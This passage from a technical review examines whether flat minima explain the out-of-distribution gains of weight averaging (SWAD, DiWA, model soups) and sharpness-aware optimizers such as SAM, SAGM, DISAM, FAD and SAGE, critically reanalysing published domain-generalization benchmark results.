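Adding more models to the average soon stops helping, because the error cannot fall below the covariance. SWAD averages weights from a single run, and models from the same run tend to make the same mistakes. Ramé and colleagues therefore proposed Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), which averages weights from separate runs. It takes each run's weights from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. All the runs start from the same pretrained network but differ in hyperparameters and in the order of the training examples. The uniform version averages every run. The restricted version goes through the runs in order of validation accuracy and keeps a run only if adding it doesn't lower the average's validation accuracy.

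### Which shifts averaging should help with

Unlike the flatness account, the decomposition implies that averaging should help under diversity shift but not under correlation shift.

To show that variance grows under diversity shift, Ramé and colleagues treat the network as so wide that training barely changes its internal features. They also assume that the training inputs are dissimilar to one another. If every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, the variance at a target input x is roughly

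var(x) = 1 − Σ k(x, xₛ)², summed over the training inputs xₛ,

where k measures the similarity of two inputs. If x has a similarity of 0.9 to one training input and 0 to the rest, the variance is 0.19. If the closest similarity is only 0.1, it is 0.99. Training fixes the predictions near the training data but leaves runs free to disagree elsewhere, and averaging reduces that disagreement.

Correlation shift affects the bias. If color predicts the label in training, nearly every run will learn to use color, and their average will use it too. When the relation reverses at test time, the runs make the same errors, and averaging cannot correct them.

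However, diversity shift can raise the bias as well as the variance, so the kinds of shift don't match the kinds of error exactly. The formula for bias has a second term, which covers target inputs that never occur in training, and diversity shift produces such inputs by definition. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this term and suggest that good pretraining can reduce it by giving source and target images similar features.

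They tested the prediction about correlation shift on Colored MNIST. The table gives accuracy on two held-out domains, one where the relation between color and label reverses and one where color agrees with the label 90% of the time. The running average is Arpit and colleagues' average of the weights over nearly all of one run. Fishr is designed to learn features that work in every training domain.

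| Method | Reversed, model chosen on training domains | Reversed, model chosen on the target | 90% agreement, model chosen on training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.3 | 21.5 | 71.5 |
| Running average | 10.0 | 10.2 | 68.9 |
| Predictions of 20 runs, averaged | 9.9 | 9.9 | 71.0 |
| Weights of 20 runs, averaged | 10.6 | 10.6 | 69.1 |
| Fishr | 10.1 | 58.9 | 72.3 |

Averaging fails here, as predicted, and so does the ensemble. The first column is weak evidence because every method scores about 10%. In the second, ERM benefits from the use of target data to choose among 20 runs, which isn't possible for a plain average of all the runs. But the running average was selected the same way and still reached only 10.2%.

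The last column suggests a second cause of the failure. Averaging predictions lowered performance by only 0.5 points relative to ERM, but averaging the weights of the same number of runs lowered it by 2.4. Bias should affect both equally, so some of the drop from weight averaging probably comes from the locality term.

These results support the ensemble account, but they do not refute the theorem behind SWAD. The theorem assumes that one labeling rule holds in every domain, so it does not cover correlation shift. Experiments under diversity shift compare the two accounts more directly.

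### Flatter solutions that are no more accurate

If flatness explains the gain from averaging, another method that flattens the solution equally should do about as well. Ramé and colleagues tested this by comparing ERM, SAM and the running average on OfficeHome, with Art as the held-out domain. They used the Hessian trace to measure flatness on both the training domains and Art.

SAM's solutions were about as flat as the averaged ones or flatter, but they were less accurate on Art. Combining SAM with the running average gave flatter solutions than either method alone, but was no more accurate than the running average. In this experiment, the added flatness did not improve OOD accuracy.

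They also used SAM in every one of the runs that DiWA averages. These are the accuracies on Art:

| Final model | Ordinary runs | SAM runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Restricted average of up to 20 runs | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Average of 20 runs | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Average of 60 runs | 67.7 | 67.4 |

SAM may have helped the single model slightly, although a standard error of 1.3 points on the ERM result makes this uncertain. SAM lowered the accuracy of all three averages. The drop was clearest for the restricted average, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.1. The average of 60 runs dropped by only 0.3 points, and that result has no error estimate.

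Cha and colleagues had already found the same conflict in their own experiments:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD with SAM | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

Adding SAM to SWAD lowered the average across five datasets from 66.9% to 65.5%. Without TerraIncognita, the drop shrinks from 1.4 points to about 0.6. SAM also does badly on TerraIncognita without SWAD, so the combination may not be the problem there. Still, SAM did not improve SWAD on any of the five datasets.

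The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SAM. Cha and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters when they tested SAM alone but used default values when they combined it with SWAD. They did the same with CORAL, though, and adding SWAD still raised CORAL's average by 2.8 points. In the DiWA experiment, SAM's radius varied between runs from 0.001 to 0.05, so a single bad default cannot explain that result.

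### Why SAM might spoil an average

Cha and colleagues themselves suggested that SAM makes the weights along a run less diverse, so averaging them helps less. This explanation is close to the ensemble account. Ramé and colleagues later tested it on Art by comparing how often two checkpoints made different errors with how often they erred on the same image. Checkpoints from a SAM run were much less diverse than those from an ordinary run.

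The decomposition shows how SAM could improve each model and still harm their average. Suppose SAM lowers the variance from 0.20 to 0.16 but raises the covariance from 0.05 to 0.07. A single model gets better, but the combined contribution of variance and covariance to the error of a 20-model average rises from 0.0575 to 0.0745.

A similar pattern appears in ensembles that average predictions. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff*, trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks using SAM with different radii and tested them on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. As sharpness fell, the individual networks became more accurate on corrupted images but less diverse, and combining them improved accuracy less. This tradeoff was stronger in narrower networks and in networks with many weights removed.

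This evidence partly favors flatness, because the individual networks performed better under distribution shift. It also shows why the flattest networks may not make the best ensemble.

Their theory, which assumes Gaussian data and a quadratic loss, gives a reason for the loss of diversity. In a direction with curvature h, one ordinary training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance between two runs by 1 − ηh. With SAM, the factor is 1 − η(h + ρh²), so the distance shrinks faster. For η = 0.1, h = 1 and ρ = 0.5, ten ordinary steps leave 35% of the original distance and ten SAM steps leave 20%.

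But a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so SAM cannot find a flatter minimum in this model. Sharpness falls only because the weights get closer to the minimum, where the slope is smaller. The theory explains why runs become similar, but it doesn't show that flat minima in real networks are less diverse than sharp ones.

### How much diversity adds

If diversity matters as much as the ensemble account suggests, averaging separate runs should work better than averaging along one run. It did on Art, where the running average reached 65.0% and DiWA with 20 runs reached 67.3%. Ramé and colleagues also found that averages of more diverse weights gained more over their individual members, and that this relationship became steeper as the number of averaged models grew.

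The advantage is smaller across all five DomainBed datasets. The second column below shows results for networks whose new classification layer had some training by itself before the whole network was fine-tuned.

| Method | Random classifier | Classifier trained first |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Running average of one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Predictions of 20 runs, averaged | 67.1 | 67.2 |
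| Weights of 20 runs, averaged | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Weights of 60 runs, averaged | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Averaging along one run adds 2.0 points to ERM. Averaging 20 separate runs instead adds only another 0.2 points with a randomly initialized classifier. The best DiWA result, 68.0%, beats SWAD by 1.1 points, but it uses 60 runs and a better starting point for the classifier. Most of the benefit of averaging is therefore available within a single run, where the models are least diverse. This suggests that diversity between runs adds to the gain but is not its main source. The result is consistent with the decomposition, because separate runs also lie further apart and so have a larger locality term.

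The ensemble of predictions is a better test of the basic idea. In both columns, the ensemble's average is within 0.4 points of DiWA's with the same number of runs. Averaging predictions leaves every network at its original place on the loss surface, so most of the improvement does not require a flat minimum.

### What the loss surface still explains

The best defense of the flatness explanation is that the experiment on Art measured flatness too crudely. It used the Hessian trace, which ignores the direction of a displacement and changes when the weights are rescaled. Art is also only one domain of one dataset. On PACS, Cha and colleagues found SWAD's solutions flatter than SAM's in every comparison.

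*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training, SWA and SAM from the same starting weights, using an image network on CIFAR-100 and a graph network that summarizes computer code. SWA's solution lay in the same basin as the ordinary one, while SAM's lay in a different basin, with a region of high loss in between. Measuring the trace at each solution would not reveal these differences.

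SAM's solution also lay close to a steep side of its basin. A small step toward the ordinary solution led to about twice the loss of an equal step the other way, whereas the loss around SWA's solution was nearly symmetric. If a distribution shift moved the loss surface so that each solution sat further toward that side, it could therefore hurt SAM's solution more, even if its average curvature were no higher. Averaging the weights along a SAM run moved the solution away from the steep side.

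The measurements of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue support the flatness explanation on only one of the two tasks. The gains are measured by accuracy on CIFAR-100 and by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the code task.

| Task and measure | Ordinary | SWA | SAM | SAM with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, largest eigenvalue | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| CIFAR-100, gain | – | 1.62 | 1.82 | 2.24 |
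| Code, largest eigenvalue | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |
| Code, gain | – | 0.83 | 0.57 | 1.10 |

On CIFAR-100, flatter solutions had larger gains. On the code task, SWA's eigenvalue was no lower than ordinary training's, yet SWA improved the score more than SAM did. On that task, averaging must have helped in some way that the eigenvalue does not capture.

SAM and averaging also worked together on both tasks, unlike in the experiments on Art and DomainBed. The combination beat both SAM alone and averaging alone on a little under half of the 42 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues tested. They left out domain generalization because Cha and colleagues had already covered it, so their benchmark doesn't test whether the combination helps under that kind of shift. Ramé and colleagues explain the contrast with Art and DomainBed by the larger variance under diversity shift, which makes a loss of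 diversity more harmful. That fits the results, but the training setups also differ in many other ways, including pretraining and run length.

The variance analysis relies on two doubtful assumptions. It assumes that training barely changes a network's features, although fine-tuning a ResNet-50 changes all its layers. It also assumes that training images are dissimilar, although hundreds of photographs of dogs have much in common. Ramé and colleagues sketch a way to relax the second assumption but leave the full proof to later work. Only the link between variance and diversity shift depends on these assumptions, and the four-part decomposition holds without them.

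The ensemble account also leaves a small part of the gain unexplained. On Art, averaging the weights of 20 runs gave 67.3%, but averaging their predictions gave 66.1%. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found a similar advantage under shift after fine-tuning 72 copies of CLIP on ImageNet with different settings. The right-hand column gives mean accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet.

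| Final model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Single model with the best ImageNet accuracy | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Predictions averaged | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Weights averaged | 79.97 | 51.45 |

Averaging the weights gave lower accuracy than the ensemble on ImageNet but higher accuracy under shift. Wortsman and colleagues relate the difference to the loss surface. For two models averaged equally, their approximation amounts to

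loss of averaged weights − loss of ensemble ≈ (V − C)/8.

C is the curvature of the loss along the line between the two models. V measures how much the difference between the two models' scores varies across the classes to which the averaged model assigns high probability, and it is small when that model is confident. The approximation correlated strongly with the actual differences.

For a given V, a loss that curves more strongly between the two models favors averaging their weights, which is the opposite of what the usual argument for flatness suggests. The models then sit on opposite walls of a valley, and their average lies near the bottom. The average benefits from this central position, and it benefits more when the valley's walls are steeper.

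The shape of the surface also decides whether averaging is possible at all. Ramé and colleagues repeated the comparison on Art after relaxing one of DiWA's conditions at a time:

| How the 20 runs differ | Weights averaged | Predictions averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Same initial classifier, similar hyperparameters | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different initial classifiers | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Widely different hyperparameters | 56.6 | 64.3 |

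Initializing the models with different classifiers improved the ensemble but made the weight average worse. When the hyperparameters varied widely, the weight average did worse than a single ERM model. Weight averaging therefore requires a low-loss path between the models. This is a weaker requirement than a flat minimum, and you can't tell whether it is met from the sharpness of any one model.

### Other explanations and recent work

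Both explanations remain in use. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025), a study of domain generalization, treats weight averaging as a low-compute approximation to an ensemble. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes flatness as the common intuition for why averaging works.

A simpler explanation is that averaging reduces the random movement of the weights, as lowering the learning rate does. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaging gave small but consistent gains on ordinary test data. Averaged weights performed much better than the current weights early in training, but the gap narrowed toward the end. The paper attributes the narrowing to the falling learning rate, which also reduces this random movement.

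This could matter for SWAD, because both SWAD and the ERM baseline it beats keep the learning rate constant. Some of SWAD's advantage might disappear against ERM with a falling learning rate. The explanation works less well for DiWA, which combines weights from separate runs.

*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) proposes a general theory of merging networks that were fine-tuned separately. It divides the merged model's error into a part due to incomplete optimization and a part due to poor generalization. The trade-off between the two explains why merging can fail badly when the individual models have trained for too long. Experiments with thousands of fine-tuned models on 20 image tasks agreed with the theory. The paper mainly examines how training settings affect a merged model, so it doesn't settle which account is right under distribution shift.

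*The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) examines medical imaging models trained on separate, dissimilar domains. The straight line between the weights of two such models can cross a region of high loss, and their average may land in it. DiWA avoids this problem because each run trains on all the source domains together. Training a separate model for each hospital would increase diversity, but the weights might end up too far apart to average.

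Weight averaging may also work because it combines the different features that the models use. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) studied WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The averaged model correctly classified many images that both original models got wrong. The original models relied on different features, and the averaged model used a more varied set.

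Averaging the scores of two models that are both wrong can produce the right answer. Suppose the correct class is A. One model gives A a score of 1 because of the animal's shape, but gives B 1.5 because of the background. The other also gives A 1, but gives C 1.5 because of the fur. If all other scores are zero, the averages are 1 for A and 0.75 for both B and C, so the combined model chooses A.

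Averaging can help with misleading features if the models rely on different ones. This can't happen on Colored MNIST, which has only two classes and a single misleading cue that all the models share. With more classes and more cues, the gain depends on whether the models make different mistakes, and each model's sharpness provides no information about that.

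## Does training for flatness raise accuracy under shift?

Weight averaging flattens a solution as a side effect, and it also works like an ensemble. SAM more directly tests whether training for flatness raises accuracy under shift, because its objective includes the highest loss among nearby weights. But a gain in accuracy is evidence that flatness caused it only if the SAM network is flatter than the baseline and the comparison is fair.

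### Eight versions of SAM on four shifts

Schapiro and Zhao compared SAM and seven variants with Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. They trained each network on one source domain and tested it on a target domain without retraining. Rotated MNIST turns the target digits by 60 degrees. Color MNIST changes brightness by adding 1 to every pixel value, and is unrelated to the reversed color cue in Colored MNIST. In Cover Type, a network predicts the kind of forest at a location, training on locations near water and testing on locations far from it. In Portraits, it predicts the gender of students in yearbook photos, training on the oldest photos and testing on the newest.

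| Optimizer | Settings tried | Rotated MNIST | Color MNIST | Cover Type | Portraits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 | 25.3 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 86.4 | 66.6 |
| K-SAM | 5 | 26.0 | 95.4 | 70.1 | 87.7 | 69.8 |
| ASAM | 5 | 26.1 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 69.9 |
| SAM | 5 | 26.1 | 93.9 | 72.3 | 87.8 | 70.0 |
| NoSAM | 5 | 24.8 | 95.3 | 72.5 | 87.7 | 70.1 |
| ESAM | 10 | 25.8 | 95.7 | 72.4 | 88.3 | 70.5 |
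| LookSAM | 15 | 25.8 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 88.1 | 70.8 |
| FisherSAM | 20 | 27.2 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 88.7 | 71.4 |
| FriendlySAM | 15 | 26.8 | 95.6 | 73.6 | 90.8 | 71.7 |

ASAM uses the adaptive perturbation of Kwon and colleagues, and FisherSAM scales the perturbation by an estimate of the Fisher information. FriendlySAM removes the part of the perturbation that the current batch shares with the full dataset. The other methods mainly save computation. K-SAM uses only the examples with the highest loss, LookSAM computes the extra gradient every fifth step, ESAM perturbs a random part of the weights, and NoSAM perturbs only the normalization layers.

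Schapiro and Zhao report that SAM beat Adam by a relative 4.76% on average, or 3.4 percentage points. Color MNIST accounts for about two-thirds of that gain. On the other three datasets, SAM gained 1.6 points on average. The paper's figure of 8.01% uses the best variant for each dataset, which nobody could pick without seeing the target results. The best single variant, FriendlySAM, gained 5.1 points.

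The setup of the comparison also favored SAM. All the SAM variants used Adam for their descent step with a learning rate of 0.01, but the Adam baseline used 0.001, so some of the gain could come from the learning rate alone. Schapiro and Zhao also reported the best accuracy from several settings of each variant, but they list only one setting for Adam.

The averages in the table follow the number of settings closely. The four variants with more than five settings are also the four most accurate, which would happen one time in 70 if the number of settings made no difference. These variants may be better anyway, but picking the best of many noisy results also raises a score. Adam's accuracy on Portraits has a listed spread of 1.25 points over three seeds. If all settings were equally good and had that spread, the best of five three-seed averages would exceed the true value by about 0.8 points,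 and the best of 15 by about 1.3. Luck in the search could therefore explain much of SAM's 1.3-point gain on Portraits, but FriendlySAM's 4.4-point gain is too large to explain this way.

They also tested the variants in gradual domain adaptation. SAM's average gain over Adam was only 0.7 points there, and the ranking of the variants changed. On Rotated MNIST, K-SAM scored 8.7 points below Adam, and LookSAM scored 4.3 points below Adam.

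Schapiro and Zhao's experiments show that SAM can help under several shifts, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Schapiro and Zhao did not measure the sharpness of any of these networks, so the experiments don't show whether the better ones were flatter.

### How pooled flatness can mislead

DomainBed networks train on several domains at once, and SAM perturbs the weights using the average loss over all of them. That average can be flat even when each domain's own loss is steep.

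Suppose that near the current weights, as one weight increases, the loss on photos has a slope of +5 and the loss on cartoons has a slope of −5. The average loss is flat, with zero slope and no curvature, but increasing the weight by 0.1 raises the loss on photos by 0.5 and lowers the loss on cartoons by 0.5. With a radius of 0.1, the average loss has a sharpness of 0, while the loss on each domain has a sharpness of 0.5.

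When changes in loss cancel across domains, the pooled loss can look flatter, but never sharper, than the domains are on average. This is because pooled sharpness is measured with one perturbation for all the domains, while separate measurements use the worst perturbation for each. The difference matters because a new domain may resemble one of the training domains much more than their average.

### Adapting SAM to several domains

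In *Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start from a defect in SAM's objective. SAM minimizes the worst nearby loss, which is the sum of the loss itself and the rise around it, so it can prefer a deep, sharp minimum to a shallower, flat one. For example, it prefers a minimum with a loss of 0.1 and a rise of 0.3 (0.4 in total) to a flatter one with a loss of 0.4 and a rise of 0.1 (0.5 in total). An earlier variant, GSAM, also reduces the rise, but this can increase the loss itself.

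Their method, SAGM, minimizes

L(w) + L_p(w) − α·∇L(w)·∇L_p(w),

where L_p(w) is the loss after SAM's uphill step. The last term rewards gradients that point the same way before and after that step, so that one update can reduce the loss, the perturbed loss and the gap between them. Both gradients come from the pooled data, so SAGM does not check whether the domains agree with each other.

SAGM's algorithm adds the ordinary gradient, g, to a second gradient computed at a distance of ρ − α‖g‖ uphill instead of ρ. If ρ is 0.05, g has length 1 and α is 0.001, the larger value Wang and colleagues tried, the distance is 0.049 instead of 0.05. Yet they found that the matching term, which shortens the distance, raised average accuracy from 64.8% to 66.1%. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change, unless the gradients were much longer than 1.

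Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, address a different problem. Domains that the network has not yet learned well tend to have large gradients, so they dominate the direction of SAM's uphill step. Their method, DISAM, gives domain i the following weight in that step:

a_i − (2λ/M)·(L_i − average loss of the domains),

where a_i is the domain's share of the training data, M is the number of domains and λ is usually 0.1. Three equally large domains with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 would get weights of 0.353, 0.347 and 0.300 instead of 0.333 each. Only the uphill step changes, and the extra computation is negligible. DISAM also works as an addition to other versions of SAM.

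The table gives their results for held-out domains with a ResNet-50.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 43.8 | 63.9 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| GSAM | 85.9 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 47.0 | 44.6 | 65.1 |
| SAGM | 86.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 66.1 |
| SAM with DISAM | 87.3 | 80.1 | 70.7 | 47.9 | 45.8 | 66.4 |
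| SAGM with DISAM | 87.5 | 80.7 | 71.0 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 67.0 |

SAM gained only 0.3 points over ERM when measured against the 64.2% average from Cha and colleagues, who reran ERM and also produced the SAM results. SAGM and DISAM improve on SAM by 1.6 and 1.9 points, but by only about 0.7 and 1.2 points when TerraIncognita is excluded. The best combination in the table is level with SWAD, which averaged 66.9% and computes one gradient per step instead of two.

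SAM's poor result on TerraIncognita seems to come more from poor training than from the shift. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM scored below ERM there at every radius they tried, and that the training domains converged less evenly under SAM. On images from the training domains, SAM reached 88.9% and ERM 93.6%. Adding DISAM raised SAM's accuracy on these images to 94.8%. Across the five datasets, DISAM raised SAM's accuracy by 1.6 points on the training domains and 1.9 on the held-out ones, so much of its benefit may come from learning the training domains better.

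With CLIP, the effect of SAM depended on the fine-tuning method. SAM raised the accuracy of CoOp, which trains only a text prompt, from 73.4% to 74.2%. It lowered the accuracy of CLIPood from 77.9% to 76.9%, mostly because of a 4.5-point drop on DomainNet. DISAM reached 74.8% with CoOp and 78.8% with CLIPood.

A third method, FAD, penalizes steep slopes as well as rises in the loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, add this penalty to the training loss:

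α·S_max(w) + (1 − α)·ρ·max ‖∇L(w + δ)‖, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

At the minimum of a quadratic loss, the slope part is ρ²λ_max, which is twice S_max, so the two parts contain the same information. They differ where the loss is less regular, for example when the ball covers several minima. Each FAD update needs four gradients.

FAD averaged 65.3% on the five datasets, compared with 64.1% for SAM and 63.3% for Adam in the same experiments. Unlike SAM in earlier tests, FAD also improved SWAD, from 65.3% to 66.5%. SAM did slightly better than Adam on TerraIncognita here (45.7% versus 44.4%), so SAM does not fail on that dataset in every setup.

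SAGM, DISAM and FAD seek flat regions using only the training domains. In *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Shin, Bae and colleagues (2024) argue that this cannot ensure good results on a new domain, because the usual bounds contain a divergence term that training cannot reduce. Their method, UDIM, imitates an unseen domain by changing the training inputs slightly in the direction the network is most sensitive to. It then penalizes the largest difference between the losses on the changed and original inputs, over nearby weights where the original loss stays low. This favors weights around which both losses are flat.

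SAM and its variants did little to reduce this difference on PACS. Shin and colleagues report that UDIM was consistently more accurate than these methods, especially when the training data contained little information about different domains.

Their theory is less convincing. It replaces the divergence with the largest difference in loss between the source and any possible domain. The target is one of those domains, so the bound holds almost by definition, and computing it would require target data. Slightly changed images can stand in for the target when the shift is small, but they may be a poor substitute when the shift is from photographs to sketches.

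In the example with slopes of +5 and −5, if the two domains have equal losses and equal amounts of data, DISAM gives them equal weights and their gradients still cancel. SAGM and FAD also start from the pooled gradient, which is zero. UDIM could detect the problem if its changed inputs made the loss respond differently to the weights, but it does not compare the training domains with each other.

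### Combining flatness with gradient alignment

Ballas and Diou argue that a solution should be flat and that the gradients of different domains should agree there. They suppose that K training domains are a random sample from a larger population of domains. For large K and small σ, the expected loss over that population exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(2K) + (σ²/2)·tr(H).

H is the average Hessian, Σ measures how much the gradients vary between domains, and σ is the size of random noise in the trained weights. The first term is large when the gradients differ between domains in flat directions, and the second is large when the loss is sharp.

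For a single weight, H is the curvature h. If slopes of +5 and −5 are equally common, Σ is 25. The next table uses K = 3 and σ = 0.1.

| Curvature h | Disagreement term | Sharpness term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.167 | 0.005 | 4.172 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.050 | 0.467 |
| 30 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.289 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.500 | 0.542 |

The flattest solution is the worst here, as in the earlier example where the shift tilts the loss surface. Ballas and Diou prove that neither the sharpness term nor the disagreement term bounds the other, even for quadratic losses, so a method that reduces only sharpness can leave the disagreement term arbitrarily large.

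The formula favors flatness only because of the noise. When σ = 0, only the disagreement term remains, and it falls as the curvature rises. Ballas and Diou suggest that the noise could come from the optimizer, but a network's weights are fixed when it is in use. The approximation also assumes many training domains, but most DomainBed tests have three.

Their method, SAGE, changes both of SAM's steps. The uphill step moves equally far in every main direction of each layer's gradient, rather than mostly along the largest. The downhill step adds random noise of size γ(1 − S), where S is the average cosine similarity between the domains' gradients. If two domains have slopes of +5 and −5, S is −1 and the noise is largest, so the optimizer tends to leave such points. Ballas and Diou acknowledge that their theorem motivates these steps but does not prove they reduce either term.

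They tested SAGE on a CLIP network and took the results for the other methods from another paper:

| Method | Aim | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 75.5 |
| GSAM | Flatness | 76.1 |
| SAM | Flatness | 76.2 |
| SAGM | Flatness | 76.4 |
| DISAM | Flatness, with domain losses | 76.5 |
| GGA | Gradient alignment | 77.1 |
| SAGE | Both | 78.9 |

GGA, which looks for weights where the domains' gradients agree and has no flatness term, did better than all SAM versions. This supports the idea that pooled flatness misses something. SAGE's lead is harder to interpret because its training setup may differ from the one used for the copied results. In the DISAM experiments, for example, ERM with the same kind of network averaged 76.7%, and CLIPood with DISAM reached 78.8%, almost the same as SAGE.

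The OfficeHome tests suggest that neither component explains most of SAGE's advantage over ERM. SAGE reached 87.1% accuracy, which fell to 86.8% without the noise and to 86.3% without the new uphill direction. The copied result for ERM is 84.1%, but Muon, an optimizer designed for neither flatness nor alignment, reached 85.5% in the paper's own runs. Nearly half of SAGE's three-point gain over ERM therefore seems possible without optimizing for flatness or alignment.

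### Equal time and equal tuning

Zhang and colleagues also recorded training times in the FAD experiments, so readers can compare the optimizers at roughly equal computing time. The accuracies are averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and NICO++, which contains photos of objects in different surroundings, such as grass or water.

| Optimizer | Steps | Training time, seconds | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
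| Adam | 5,000 | 1,614 | 76.3 |
| Adam | 10,000 | 3,050 | 76.2 |
| SAM | 5,000 | 3,326 | 77.1 |
| Adam | 15,000 | 4,479 | 77.3 |
| SGD | 15,000 | 4,992 | 77.0 |
| FAD | 5,000 | 5,058 | 78.7 |
| SAM | 10,000 | 6,507 | 77.6 |

FAD beats Adam by 2.4 points when both train for the same number of steps, and by 1.4 points when they train for roughly the same time. Three-quarters of that 1.4-point lead comes from PACS, where FAD is 4.2 points ahead. On OfficeHome, the longer Adam run is slightly better than FAD. SAM is 0.9 points ahead of Adam when both train for about 3,000 seconds. However, the longest Adam run beats the shortest SAM run and comes within 0.3 points of the SAM run that took 6,507 seconds.

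Part of the gain from training for flatness can also come from choosing a better ordinary optimizer. With the same number of random hyperparameter trials for each optimizer, SAM averaged 66.4% accuracy over six datasets and Adam 65.6%. AdaBelief and AdaHessian, which adapt their step sizes in other ways and do not seek flat minima, reached 66.2% and 66.3%. FAD reached 67.6%, so its advantage is clearer than SAM's.

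These comparisons come from researchers testing their own methods. The CLIP results that Ballas and Diou copied are closer to an independent check on SAGM and DISAM. In those results, SAGM leads SAM by 0.2 points instead of 1.6, and DISAM leads it by 0.3 instead of 1.9. The stronger pretrained network may leave less room for improvement, but the original leads could also have depended on a particular setup.

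### Was flatness the cause?

Three of these papers measured something like sharpness, mainly on PACS, and in each case the flattest method was also the most accurate.

The best evidence comes from the FAD paper, in which Zhang and colleagues compared the Hessians of networks trained with six optimizers on the art, cartoon and photo domains of PACS. Networks trained with SGD, Adam and AdamW had a high Hessian trace and a high largest eigenvalue. Both values were much lower with SAM, GAM (which penalizes only the steepest nearby slope) and FAD, and lowest with FAD. SAM, GAM and FAD also had the highest average accuracy on PACS, at 85.3%, 86.1% and 88.2% respectively. This agrees with the claim that flatness helps, though six optimizers on one choice of training domains are a small sample.

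The SAGM and DISAM measurements are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues measured how much the loss rose after a step along the gradient, and found the smallest rise for SAGM. They appear to have used the held-out domains, since they attribute the small rises on photos to the networks' high accuracy there. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the gradient varied between batches from the held-out domain, and found less variation for DISAM than for SAM. As in the speech deepfake study, low sharpness on test data may simply reflect fewer mistakes.

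Wang and colleagues found that SAGM beat ERM on PACS by 0.9 points on the held-out domain and by 1.0 on the training domains, so its benefit was no larger under shift. A general improvement in learning could explain both gains.

Measurements on TerraIncognita would be more informative, because SAM did worse than ERM there in some experiments. If the SAM networks were flatter but less accurate, flatness would not be enough to ensure accuracy under shift. If they were sharper, SAM would have failed to find flatter minima, and its lower accuracy would be little evidence about whether flatness helps. A standard Hessian measurement on the networks Zhang and colleagues trained could show which is the case.

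SAM also changes training in ways that a sharpness value does not measure. Schapiro and Zhao cite a 2023 study by Wen, Li and Ma, which found that the flatness of the final solution does not fully explain SAM's benefit on in-distribution data. They list other possible causes from earlier research: SAM can make a network less sensitive to wrong labels, prevent harmful overfitting to noise, and change which features the network learns.

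The NoSAM results also make it less convincing that flatness explains SAM's gains. NoSAM perturbs only the normalization layers, which usually contain very few of a network's weights, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy in Schapiro and Zhao's experiments, compared with 70.0% for full SAM. If SAM helped by flattening the loss in every direction, restricting it to so few weights should have made it less effective.

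## Do learning rate and pretraining explain the correlations?

Many training choices besides SAM change a network's sharpness. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has an especially strong effect, and it can also change OOD accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shape of the minimum. Sharpness and OOD accuracy could therefore be correlated only because both depend on the learning rate or on pretraining. If so, measuring sharpness would not help predict OOD accuracy when we already know how a network was trained.

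### How the learning rate affects sharpness

Near a minimum with curvature h, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. A network training at a rate of 0.1 can't settle in a minimum with curvature above 20, while at a rate of 0.01 the limit is 200.

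This argument concerns ordinary sharpness, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also falls as the learning rate rises, in both the ResNets and the transformers they trained on CIFAR-10. They note that the benefit of a large learning rate is closely tied to the random noise in training, which also depends on batch size, momentum and weight decay. A study that varies all these settings may mostly be varying the amount of noise.

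When training starts from random weights, a larger learning rate often improves both flatness and accuracy. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that a rate of 0.01 gave far flatter and better baseline networks than 0.001. Yet networks trained with regularization, which people use to improve performance on new data, were generally sharper than the baselines.

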